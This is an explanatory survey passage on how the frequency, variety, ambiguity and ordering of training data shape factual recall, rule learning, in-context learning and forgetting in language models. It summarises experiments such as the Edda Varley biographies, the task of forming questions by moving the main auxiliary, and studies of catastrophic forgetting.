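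If this is why the loss stalls, a model that starts with good attention patterns should skip the plateau. An attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much each position draws on each earlier one. Zucchet and colleagues trained a reference model and saved copies of it during training. They then trained a new model from the same initial parameters, but made it use the attention patterns of one saved copy throughout. When that copy came from after the plateau, the new model's loss did not stall.

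Patterns from later in the plateau generally worked better than earlier ones. Those from steps 500 and 1,000 worked worse than an untrained model's. At that stage the reference model was learning which type of answer to give, so its attention shifted from the name to phrases such as "is a native of". Attention to the name then rose throughout the plateau.

The replacement experiment is good evidence that undeveloped attention patterns hold back learning. The evidence that the patterns that develop form this particular circuit is weaker, because it comes from observing where attention goes.

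### The trade-off between common and rare people

So far, everyone has been equally common, but in real text a few people appear constantly and most appear rarely. Suppose a corpus has one million biographies of 50,000 people, and their frequencies follow a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1. The expected number of biographies of the person at rank x is

1,000,000 / (x × H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50,000 ≈ 11.397

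| Rank | Expected biographies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87,742 |
| 100 | 877 |
| 877 | 100 |
| 8,774 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 1.75 |

A uniform distribution would give everyone 20 biographies. Here, more than 80% of people can expect fewer than 10. If Edda Varley is at the last rank, she has a 17% chance of having no biography. About 2,600 of the 50,000 people will be missing from the corpus. Natural text can be just as uneven. In the corpus used for *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), mentions ranged from 9,598 to 0 for the people tested and from 165,998 to 26 for countries.

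Zucchet and colleagues found that training data in which some people appear more often than others help early in training and hurt later. A model can build its recall circuit from a small group of people who appear often and then use it for everyone else, which shortens the plateau. After that, the people who appear least often limit how much the model knows about the whole population, and the model learns about them fastest when everyone appears equally often.

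In 16,000-step training runs, exponents between 0.6 and 0.8 gave the shortest plateau for every population size. Stronger skew lengthened the plateau, probably because the model overfitted to a few people. The exponent that gave the lowest final loss was higher when the population was larger or the run was shorter, because the plateau then took up a larger share of training. Skew also affects whether a model keeps using information in its prompt, as the previous section described.

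A schedule can provide both advantages. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on a subset of people first and then on everyone equally, and it reached 94.9% accuracy on a population of 128,000. To check whether training on fewer people throughout would have done as well, they trained a model on only 83,000 people. It reached 97.7% accuracy on that group, equivalent to 63.3% on the full population.

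### Counting exposures in web text

Lu and Zhang directly measured how many exposures a fact needs. They inserted biographies of 20,000 invented people into a billion tokens of educational web text, splitting the people into nine equal groups with one biography per person in the first group, two in the second, four in the third, and so on up to 256. They tested recall by cutting off a training sentence just before the answer, which is an easier test than a question in new words.

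They also compared ordinary training with 4-bit training, which uses less precise arithmetic to save computation. The final loss on web text was only about 2% higher with 4-bit training, but the model needed 1.52 times as many exposures to reach the same recall. When the corpus contained only biographies, the loss differed by 0.5% and the model needed 1.32 times as many. The average loss can hide this difference because common facts dominate the average. In the biography corpus, the most frequent of the nine groups supplied half of all exposures.

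Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, added paraphrased documents about 2,048 invented facts to ordinary pretraining text. One fact was that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each doubling of the number of exposures raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by roughly the same amount.

A fact's share of the corpus may matter as well as the number of times it appears. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* analyses a model with limited capacity, which lowers its loss most by storing only what appears often enough to justify the capacity used. To be learned, a fact must exceed a threshold frequency, which falls as a power of model size. Below that threshold, the model may learn nothing from a set of facts, even if it has enough capacity to store them all.

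### Repetition without variety

More copies of the same text can leave a fact unusable. Allen-Zhu and Li's model trained on one biography per person failed most of the test questions, even though it predicted the start of each attribute in the training text with over 99% accuracy. A larger model that trained on each biography 1,350 times also failed. *Physics of Language Models* separates the effects of new wordings and new sentence orders:

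| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on questions |
|---|---|
| One wording, one random order | 4.4% |
| One wording, standard order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, standard order | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

Probes showed why. In the model trained on single biographies in the standard order, a probe could hardly identify a person's employer until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had linked the employer to the whole sequence of earlier sentences about birth date, city and university, which a question that gives only the person's name doesn't provide. In the model trained on five shuffled wordings, the probe could identify all six attributes almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them.

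The birth date fits this explanation. It always came straight after the name in the standard order, and the single-biography model answered 33% of questions about it, a far higher share than for the other attributes. Varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one biography. The recall circuit that Zucchet and colleagues describe may partly explain this, because a circuit learned from people with varied biographies can also recall facts about the others.

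Recent experiments consistently show that variety matters. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained on one repeated statement did much worse than models trained on varied examples at questions that required applying a fact or combining it with another. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) added increasing numbers of facts to a 32-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell on paraphrased questions before it fell on direct ones, so a fact can become harder to use before it disappears.

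A model may also need practice with the form of the question. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) compared two models that had learned the same facts about capitals. Both answered correctly at least 99.5% of the time when asked in the wording they had trained on. One had previously practised other ways of asking for facts, and it could retrieve the new facts through several of them. The other had not had that practice and mostly failed to retrieve the facts in a list format. The benefit of practice was small for forms that shared no pair of adjacent tokens with the practised ones.

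Large current models may have had enough training that wording matters less. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) ran 104 comparisons between different phrasings across 13 models and found no significant differences. These comparisons used overall scores, so individual answers could still have changed. The paper argues that these models' main difficulty is recalling facts they have already stored.

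### When paraphrasing helps

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, found that the benefit of paraphrasing depends on how a model is trained. They continued training OLMo-2 models on recent computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports. With batches of 64, repeating the original text helped the 7-billion-parameter model for about 20 exposures, but then its performance on inference questions fell sharply. Adding nine paraphrases let it improve for about 40 exposures.

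Larger batches contain more general text, which also limits overfitting. At a batch size of 256, plain repetition did nearly as well as paraphrasing on inference and better on factual recall in two of the models. Lee and colleagues suggest that batch size explains why earlier studies disagreed. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 and found large gains from paraphrasing, while another group used batches of 2,048 and found that paraphrasing harmed factual learning.

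Lee and colleagues also found no benefit from paraphrasing in a model with 1 billion parameters. Small size can't always prevent a benefit, though, because Allen-Zhu and Li got their large improvement with 124 million parameters. They trained that model from scratch on biographies for hundreds of passes, whereas Lee and colleagues gave about 100 exposures to models already trained on English.

Rewriting the material for a different purpose helped more than paraphrasing it. In another test, Lee and colleagues resumed pretraining the 7-billion-parameter model with batches of 1,024 and kept the total amount of relevant text the same. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

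| Text used for training | Factual questions | Inference questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original document | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases, blog post, textbook chapter and Q&A | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Blog post, textbook chapter and Q&A only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The blog posts, textbook chapters and Q&A pages contained the tested phrases less often than the originals did, so copying the answers doesn't explain the result. However, training on these versions alone raised the probability of a fact's exact wording the least. The best mixture therefore depends on whether the model needs to recite a fact or use it.

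Variety helps only if the model can connect the different versions of a fact. Gaber and colleagues trained a 360-million-parameter model on English and Arabic. When the model was questioned in one language, an exposure to the fact in the other language counted for only 0.9% as much as an exposure in the same language. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figure was 5.9%.

This barrier can arise even between languages with the same grammar. Gaber and colleagues made two copies of English that differed only in their tokens, and found no transfer between them. When they forced matching tokens to share half of their embeddings, an exposure in one copy was worth 82.7% of an exposure in the other. Translation into French helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models, perhaps because French and English share an alphabet and many names.

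### Rare facts in real corpora

To estimate how often facts appear in real corpora, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of relevant documents rose from 10 to 10,000. The counts are rough, since only about 60% of the documents in a hand-checked sample had all or some of the necessary information.

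People who had the background text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a model with 4.8 billion parameters after deleting the documents relevant to selected questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those with few, which the original model had also answered poorly. This makes it likely that the number of relevant documents affects accuracy.

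Kandpal and colleagues estimated from the trend across BLOOM models that, with the same training data and method, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy on rare facts. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, compared models of similar size with very different training. Their own 1-billion-parameter model, trained only on Wikipedia, correctly answered 7.4% of questions in a set dominated by rare facts. SmolLM-1.7B, trained on far more text, correctly answered 14.9%, and most of the gap came from rare facts.

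Gottesman and colleagues could count exposures more accurately because they had labelled the people, places and organisations in every document, including indirect mentions such as "the team". Their 1-billion-parameter model answered 66% of questions whose subject and answer often appeared together. Larger models did better on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but hardly any better on rarer ones.

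Frequency didn't determine every result. The model learned some facts that had appeared ten times or fewer in a stretch of training and forgot others that had appeared more than a thousand times. Among very common facts, it was more likely to answer correctly when the training text had explicitly named both the subject and the answer. Some answers switched between correct and incorrect from one checkpoint to another, a sign of unsettled meaning. The more often an answer switched, the more easily a false statement in the prompt could override it.

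In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) studied nanochat, a family of small models trained on a public collection of educational web pages. They searched that collection for documents that answer each question in two standard question sets. Models with about 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions with more than 50 such documents as on questions with 1 to 5. One of these models correctly answered at most 1.5% of the questions for which the search found no such document.

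Frequency made no such difference in a model with 561 million parameters. Gu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of capacity for memorising, but models of that size answered fewer than 9% of questions correctly even when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they may have been poor at answering questions in general. For the larger models, adding the passage improved accuracy and reduced the effect of frequency. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) also found that retrieving a relevant pretraining document helped substantially with rare questions.

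### Confident answers about unfamiliar people

Zucchet and colleagues tested a model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. Shortly after the plateau, as the model began to learn about the people it was trained on, it also began to give confident wrong answers about the others. This raised its loss on them above the no-knowledge baseline, which it would have matched by relying only on general statistics.

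The model was still less confident about people absent from its training data than about people in it, so its confidence could help identify some of these errors. The experiment doesn't show whether another training run would produce the same wrong city for the same absent person. If the city changed with the random seed, the meaning would be unstable as well as wrong.

These confident errors make it harder to teach the model about new people by fine-tuning, because it first has to unlearn its wrong answers. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, its performance on the original 64,000 collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people worsened the damage. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the final damage but did not prevent the early collapse.

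The attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning, so the recall circuit probably stayed intact. Zucchet and colleagues reproduced the collapse in a tiny network with no attention layers, which suggests that new associations in the MLPs had corrupted the old ones.

Further training helped when the model had already seen the people involved. In one run, 8,000 common people appeared about 89 times each and 120,000 others about 11 times each. The model knew about half of the facts about the less common group. Fine-tuning on that group raised its accuracy to nearly 70%, without the rapid damage that training on new people had caused.

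Earlier exposure also matters when existing models are trained further. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued the training of several models on documents with updated knowledge. How often an entity had appeared in pretraining best predicted whether a model learned or kept the new information, and none of the models ever learned certain rare entities. Extra repetition did not solve this. When a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same documents 100 times, its factual recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, even though its loss on the text did not rise.

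## What happens when the data leave the rule undecided?

Training data can be consistent and still leave open what a model should learn. Two rules may give the same answer for every training example but different answers for other cases. The training loss on those examples is then the same for both rules, so it cannot determine which one the model learns. In experiments with small models, that depends on the rest of the training data, on the architecture and sometimes only on the random seed.

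### Two rules for forming a question

To turn an English statement into a yes-or-no question, a speaker moves an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A learner could get this right by moving the first auxiliary in the sentence or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause, because here they are the same word. The two rules disagree about "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move":

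| Rule | Resulting question |
|---|---|
| Move the first auxiliary | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? |
| Move the main auxiliary | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

Only the main-auxiliary rule gives correct English. It is hierarchical because it depends on which clause each verb belongs to, whereas the first-auxiliary rule depends only on word order. Any finite set of sentences fits many grammars, so a child may need some built-in preference to arrive at the right one. Linguists call this problem the poverty of the stimulus.

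In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied how training data affect which of these rules a model learns. The paper appeared at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2025 as *Data Drives Unstable Hierarchical Generalization in LMs*. They trained six-layer transformers from scratch on sentences with a vocabulary of 72 words, and repeated each main experiment with 50 random seeds. Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The out-of-distribution test used only sentences on which the rules disagree, so a model scores 100% if it always moves the main auxiliary and 0% if it always moves the first.

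All the models scored 100% on new questions of the familiar kind. A developer who tested only those could not have told which rule a model had learned, or whether it had learned either.

### Sentences that favour one rule

In half of the training examples, the model read a statement and repeated it unchanged instead of turning it into a question. No auxiliary moved, so these examples gave no direct evidence about how to form a question. They could therefore include sentences like the one about the unicorn that doesn't sing. That sentence is centre-embedded, meaning that a clause comes between the main subject and its verb. In a right-branching sentence, such as the one about the dogs that do wait, the extra clause comes at the end.

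These copied sentences had a large effect on how the models formed questions. The models strongly favoured the main-auxiliary rule when all the copied sentences were centre-embedded, but none of the 50 models learned it when the copied sentences included no centre-embedding.

Qin and colleagues attribute this to the information a model needs for predicting the next word. In a right-branching sentence, the main verb follows its subject closely, so the preceding word is a good guide to the verb's form. In a centre-embedded sentence, a clause of varying length separates the subject from the verb, so the model has to track which subject goes with which verb. Once it represents sentences this way, it can also find the main auxiliary in a question.

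A similar pattern appeared when models changed verbs from past to present tense. In "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the verb should become "smiles", but a model that makes it agree with the nearest noun will write "smile". When 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most models did worse than chance on right-branching test sentences. As the proportion rose to 50%, most came to use the correct rule on both kinds of sentence.

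Small changes to the mixture mattered too. Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded copying examples with right-branching ones made the main-auxiliary rule much less likely. At the other extreme, models trained with 99% right-branching copies consistently scored 0%, which means they had learned the first-auxiliary rule. Removing the last 1% of centre-embedded sentences raised accuracy to about 25%, roughly the level of random guessing, so these models had learned neither rule. That 1% was only about 500 of the 50,000 sentences, but it supplied most of the variety in sentence structure.

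### Measuring instability

Some models kept changing their behaviour on the out-of-distribution test long after their training loss had levelled off. Qin and colleagues measured this with total variation, the average size of the change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next:

total variation = average of |accuracy at this checkpoint − accuracy at the previous one|

Suppose two training runs have the following accuracies at five checkpoints:

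| Run | Accuracy (%) | Changes (points) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 90, 95, 100, 100, 100 | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 2.5 points |
| Oscillating | 90, 30, 80, 20, 100 | 60, 50, 60, 80 | 62.5 points |

Both runs start at 90% and end at 100%, so a test of the finished models would not tell them apart. Total variation also counts steady improvement, but this adds little in a long run. Qin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps for 300,000 steps, or 150 checkpoints, so a single rise from 0% to 100% contributes less than one point.

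They then trained models on five mixtures of centre-embedded and right-branching copying examples. Every run with low total variation ended at either 100% or 0%. The mixture affected how likely each result was, but in some mixtures, such as one with 10% right-branching sentences, different stable runs learned opposite rules from the same data. Mixed data also produced more runs that never settled.

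A model can therefore learn a rule that stays stable throughout one training run but would have been different with another seed. Two models that differ only in their seed can agree on every familiar question and still disagree on every unfamiliar one.

The oscillation differs from the fluctuation that contradictory documents cause, because both rules predict the training questions, so those questions don't favour either one. On the original dataset, all the models scored 0% on the out-of-distribution test when their training loss first levelled off. Many later moved towards the main-auxiliary rule, often with large swings, and some were still swinging as the learning rate fell towards the end of training.

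### Memorising, wavering and following a rule

The pattern of stable runs ending at 100% or 0% holds only if the training sentences are varied enough. Qin and colleagues varied the number of different sentence structures among the copying examples while keeping the number of examples the same. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" count as one structure, because only the words differ. Together with the mixture experiments, this gives the following picture:

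| Copying examples | Typical result |
|---|---|
| All centre-embedded, fewer than 5 structures | Stable training, but no general rule |
| All centre-embedded, 5 to 20 structures | Accuracy oscillates and seeds disagree |
| All centre-embedded, 50 or more structures | Stable main-auxiliary rule |
| A more even mixture of the two kinds, with many structures | Some runs settle on either rule and more of them oscillate |
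| 99% right-branching, with many structures in the other 1% | Stable first-auxiliary rule |

Variety thus affects whether a model learns a general rule, and the share of centre-embedded sentences affects which rule it learns. When 99% of the copying examples were right-branching, increasing the variety of the remaining 1% took models through the same three stages, from memorising to oscillation to a stable rule.

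To check that the models with the least varied data had memorised structures, Qin and colleagues trained some with only one centre-embedded structure. These models applied the main-auxiliary rule to that structure and similar ones, but their accuracy fell to about 25% on very different ones. With five structures, accuracy no longer depended on how similar a test sentence was to the training sentences.

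The thresholds of 5 and 50 come from one artificial grammar with 72 words, and Qin and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to larger models or to models that learn many tasks. They also cite earlier research in which transformers pretrained on ordinary text, such as Wikipedia, later formed questions hierarchically.

Indirect evidence for a rule seems to help less when it comes from another language. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) first trained models on Wikipedia text in one language, with or without sentences that show verbs agreeing with their subjects rather than the nearest noun. They then trained the models on English text without such sentences and tested them on English verb agreement, where guessing scores 50%. When the first language was also English, including the sentences raised accuracy from 56.0% to 61.5%. The gain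 was 1.7 points for German, 1.0 for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese, and on a second, smaller test the German sentences made the result slightly worse.

Shared vocabulary explains part of this. When Yamaguchi and colleagues used English for both stages but gave every word a different token in the second, the benefit disappeared. Gaber and colleagues had found the same barrier to transferring facts between their two copies of English.

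### Combinations that the data don't cover

Training data may also leave a rule undecided by showing its parts but not all their combinations. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, worked out when a model can handle a missing combination by treating two pieces of text as interchangeable. An earlier version of the paper called this idea the coverage principle.

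Suppose Edda Varley was born in city A, and another invented person, Tom Arden, works there. The training data consist of questions and short answers that never name the city:

- The river in the city where Varley was born is the Lenn.
- The river in the city where Arden works is the Lenn.
- The mayor of the city where Arden works is Ilse Brandt.

Suppose the training examples name the same river for "the city where Varley was born" and "the city where Arden works", and name Ilse Brandt as mayor of the city where Arden works. A model could treat the two phrases as interchangeable and infer that Brandt is also mayor of the city where Varley was born. If the river is the only context the phrases share, this is weak evidence, because two cities can stand on the same river. The substitution would be safer if the phrases also shared a postcode and a football club.

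Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally k-equivalent if the training data contain at least k pairs of examples that differ only in those fragments, and the two answers match in every such pair. The data cover a new question if a chain of substitutions between equivalent fragments links it to a training example. Without such a chain, a model that relies on substitution has no basis for an answer.

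They tested this with transformers trained on a two-step task:

answer = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

In the example, f₁ finds the city from a person and a relation, and f₂ finds the river or mayor. The experiment used 50 symbols and filled in both functions at random, so substitution was the only pattern to exploit. On questions outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at about 2% however long training continued. This matches the one-in-50 chance of guessing correctly, as expected with random functions, because the training data are compatible with any answer to those questions.

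Coverage did not guarantee success either. If one shared context is enough to count a test question as covered, 5,000 training examples already covered every question built from familiar steps. But models trained on 10,000 examples learned questions with many supporting contexts much sooner than those with few, and still did worse on the latter after very long training. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is one reason models struggle with rare combinations in real text, where each part may be common but little evidence connects them.

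They also proved how much data this kind of learning needs. If n is the number of symbols and a model needs k shared contexts before it makes a substitution, the number of training examples has to grow roughly as

n^c, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

For k = 2, the exponent c is 2.25, and it approaches 2.5 as k increases. The measured exponent was 2.26, which means that doubling the number of symbols multiplies the data requirement by about 4.8. Increasing model size from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters barely changed the exponent, but training models to write out the intermediate result lowered it from 2.58 to 1.76 in a three-step task.

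Generalisation remained difficult when x₂ affected the answer both through f₁ and directly through f₂. In such tasks, two fragments with the same intermediate result are interchangeable only if they also share x₂. The models developed a separate representation of the intermediate result for each value of x₂. Even with about 50,000 of the 61,000 possible combinations in the training data, they did not generalise fully in the usual training time. One model reached 96% accuracy after 36,000 passes through the data, but its representations were still divided by x₂ value. A model can thus form context-dependent representations of a quantity that does not depend on context.

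In Chang and colleagues' task, the model always applies the same two functions in the same order. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. They gave models a list of functions to apply to a string of letters, and tested them on lists absent from training.

Different lists of functions can have the same effect. For example, sorting a string and then finding its most common letter gives the same result as finding that letter directly. Models trained only on final answers did well on new lists mainly when a training list had the same effect. Accuracy was 70% when every test list had an equivalent in the training data and 4% when none did. With random one-to-one letter substitutions, where no two lists were equivalent, accuracy was exactly 0%, even for lists of only two functions.

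Models that also trained on intermediate results did much better on new lists, but their accuracy fell when the test put functions in positions rarely seen in training. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a test case should count as new only if it requires a new overall function, not just a new arrangement of familiar ones. They saw a related effect when Llama-3-8B, a much larger pretrained model, predicted the output of computer programs. Fine-tuning on other programs that did the same job improved its predictions substantially, while fine-tuning on programs that did different jobs barely helped.

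### How many tasks before a model stops reciting them?

Variety also affects whether a model can work out a new task from its prompt. Suppose a model sees balls drawn from an urn and has to predict the colour of the next one. Its training data come from only two urns, one with 30% red balls and one with 80%. It then sees 100 balls from a new urn, 50 of them red.

A model that has memorised the two urns infers which one produced the draws. The 30% urn is about 800,000 times as likely as the 80% urn to produce these draws, so the model gives red a probability of 0.3. A model that counts the balls in the prompt gives the correct answer, 0.5. On the training urns, memorising works at least as well as counting and needs fewer draws, so the loss here favours memorising, even though it fails on new urns.

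*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) found that models learn a general method, rather than memorising the training tasks, if the number of tasks is large enough. Each task was a hidden set of eight coefficients, and the model had to predict a number from up to 16 noisy examples in the prompt. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more training data from the same tasks brought the model closer to memorising. Above it, more data from the same tasks brought the model closer to ridge regression, a standard statistical method that is optimal here for new tasks, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

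The threshold depends on the model and the training method as well as on the data. For a smaller model, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Raventós and colleagues lowered it by adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It roughly doubled when the number of coefficients doubled, which is slow compared with the exponential growth in the space of possible tasks.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the threshold as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In outline:

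preference for memorising = loss saved so far by memorising − extra complexity of storing the tasks

The memorising method grows more complex with each added task because it has to store every one, while the general method's complexity stays the same. Early in training, memorising has reduced the model's total prediction error only slightly, so the model may use the general method. This reduction grows as training continues, and the model may then switch to memorising. Adding tasks delays the switch, and Wurgaft and colleagues predicted and found that the delay grows faster than the number of tasks. Their formula, with only three adjustable parameters, closely matched the outputs of transformers on urn, regression and classification tasks.

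More recent experiments point to two thresholds instead of one. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer models on sequences of ten symbols, in which the probability of each symbol depended on the one before it. Each set of probabilities, called a Markov chain, was a separate task. With fewer than about 94 chains, the models memorised them and never learned to estimate a new chain's probabilities from the prompt. With more, they learned this general method first and later switched to memorising, much as in-context learning faded in Singh and colleagues' experiments. Gibson and colleagues expect the general method to last indefinitely above about 7,000 chains, a figure extrapolated from how the time before memorising grows with the number of chains.

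The random seed mattered most near the lower threshold. Of 64 models trained on 94 chains with different seeds, almost all either learned the general method early or still had not learned it after 50,000 steps. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to competition between circuits. Whichever circuit predicts better at first receives more of the gradient, which strengthens it further and leaves less for the other. To test this explanation, they slowed down the general circuit, which roughly doubled the threshold. Helping the memorising circuit, by indicating which chain each input came from, raised the threshold tenfold.

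The spread of the training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) represented regression tasks as directions on a sphere and took the training tasks from a cap around one pole. Models learned to solve tasks near the opposite pole only once the edge of the cap was about 120 degrees from its centre, regardless of the number of dimensions. Any number of tasks may therefore be too few if they all come from a small region. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), by contrast, presents a theory in which the threshold in the number of tasks remains when the training tasks have more structure, and does not depend on the test tasks.

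### Do the data choose the rule, or does the architecture?

One objection is that if the training examples fit two rules equally well, something else must decide between them. The obvious candidates are the architecture and a built-in preference for simple functions.

Architecture can affect which rule a network learns. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) gave several networks a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first and so suits nested clauses. Some of these networks clearly tended to follow the main-auxiliary rule after training on ambiguous questions.

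Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, kept the data ambiguous and varied the model. They trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were correct. The training strings fitted two rules, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other requiring proper nesting. Only the first rule accepts a string such as ")(". All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. One-layer models never learned the nesting rule, while models with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the seed and training settings.

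These results show that data alone don't determine the rule. Data still matter, though, because Qin and colleagues got a single architecture to learn either rule for questions by changing only the sentences that the model copied. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, make a similar case about a weakness that earlier researchers had attributed to transformers. In a standard dataset, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects during training, and models then fail when such a phrase is the subject, as in "The pizza in the oven burned." Models cope much better with single words in new positions. Moisio and colleagues note that the dataset has many different words but few kinds of phrase. When they added more kinds of noun phrase, the same architecture did better on phrases in new positions. Across their experiments,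 variety helped about equally with words and phrases.

A preference for simplicity is harder to test, because it is unclear which rule is simpler. Earlier research argued that transformers favour hierarchical rules because these rules describe English more simply. Qin and colleagues reply that this does not explain why models learn the first-auxiliary rule before the main-auxiliary one, or why models trained from different random seeds learn different rules. In Li and colleagues' experiments, weight decay, which is often thought to favour simple solutions, made two-layer models more likely to learn the nesting rule and three-layer models more likely to learn the counting rule.

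A defender of a simplicity preference could answer that a model has to fit all its training data, not only the questions. If it already has to track clauses to predict centre-embedded sentences, the main-auxiliary rule adds little complexity. Otherwise, moving the first auxiliary is simpler. On this account, data and simplicity decide the rule together, as in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, and Qin and colleagues' results are no evidence against a simplicity preference. The results do count against any fixed ranking of the two rules that ignores the rest of the data.

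How simple a function is also depends on the terms used to describe it. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* treats the choice of terms as part of a learner's built-in preferences. It argues that a preference for simplicity is a specific assumption about which functions are likely, and that the name makes it look like a general principle of good reasoning. Training can shape this preference. In *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), transformers trained on tasks of differing complexity learned to choose the simplest explanation that fitted the examples in the prompt.

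Accuracy on familiar cases cannot show which rule a model has learned, so Li and colleagues looked for signs of the rule inside the network. Some attention heads tracked how brackets were nested in familiar strings, and models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. A similar attention pattern predicted which of 79 question-forming models would move the main auxiliary. Disabling the heads that produced this pattern did not change how those models formed questions, so the pattern was a sign of the rule but not the mechanism that applied it.

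## Do the order and timing of examples matter?

A model trains on one batch of documents at a time, so two models can train on the same documents in different orders. They may then give different answers, even though the number, variety and consistency of their examples are identical. Suppose again that 70 documents name city A as Edda Varley's birthplace and 30 name city B. Take a very simple model that starts at even odds and has one adjustable logit for the choice between the cities. With one document per update and a learning rate of 0.5, the arithmetic gives these results:

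| Order of the documents | Final probability of city A |
|---|---|
| Random | Near 0.7 |
| All city A documents, then all city B documents | 0.09 |
| All city B documents, then all city A documents | 0.97 |

When the two kinds of document appear in random order, their updates keep offsetting each other, which holds the probability of each answer near its frequency in training. Once one kind stops appearing, the updates from the other are no longer offset, and the model comes to favour the answer in the later documents. In a real model, which stores many facts in the same parameters, later documents can also change answers about people they never mention.

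### How new facts disturb old ones

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, analyse a simplified memory in which a matrix of weights turns a key into an output. The key is a list of numbers that represents a question, and the model reads the answer off the output. One training step on a new fact changes the output for an old fact by

−learning rate × overlap of the two keys × gradient of the loss on the new fact

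The overlap is 1 for identical keys and 0 for unrelated ones. Questions about the birthplaces of Edda Varley and another invented person, Tom Arden, differ only in the name, so their keys overlap. Each step that teaches the model Arden's city therefore also moves its output for Varley towards that city.

McCloskey and Cohen described this problem in 1989 as catastrophic interference, and researchers now usually call it catastrophic forgetting. In the classical account, training only on new examples overwrites what the network learned from the old ones. A recent example is the collapse Zucchet and colleagues saw when they fine-tuned a model on new people.

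### Hidden facts and erased facts

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact. Palit and colleagues trained a transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, using separate lists of answers for each group. For example, the first group's home towns came from one half of the cities and the second group's from the other half. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on new people whose facts all came from the second group's lists.

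Recall of the first group's facts collapsed before the model had learned the new ones. Recall then partly recovered, although the training data no longer mentioned anyone in that group, and later declined slowly. When the new people's answers came from both lists, recall declined slowly for both groups, without a collapse.

The collapse happened because all the new facts at first pushed the model in the same direction, towards answers on the second list. This shifted the representations of all the old facts together and hid the first group's answers, but left the differences between those facts mostly intact. Once the model had learned the new facts individually, the shared shift no longer helped and training partly reversed it. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared part of the change from the model's logits, the collapse disappeared but the slow decline remained.

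Palit and colleagues found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, an open pretrained model, when they fine-tuned it on new facts and tested it on real facts it already knew. Recall recovered when the new facts were random details about invented people, but not when they were the manufacturers of real products. They suggest that the shared shift kept helping with the product facts because the type of product is a clue to the type of manufacturer. The two sets of facts also differed in other ways, and this was the only pretrained model they tested. With both sets, removing a single direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

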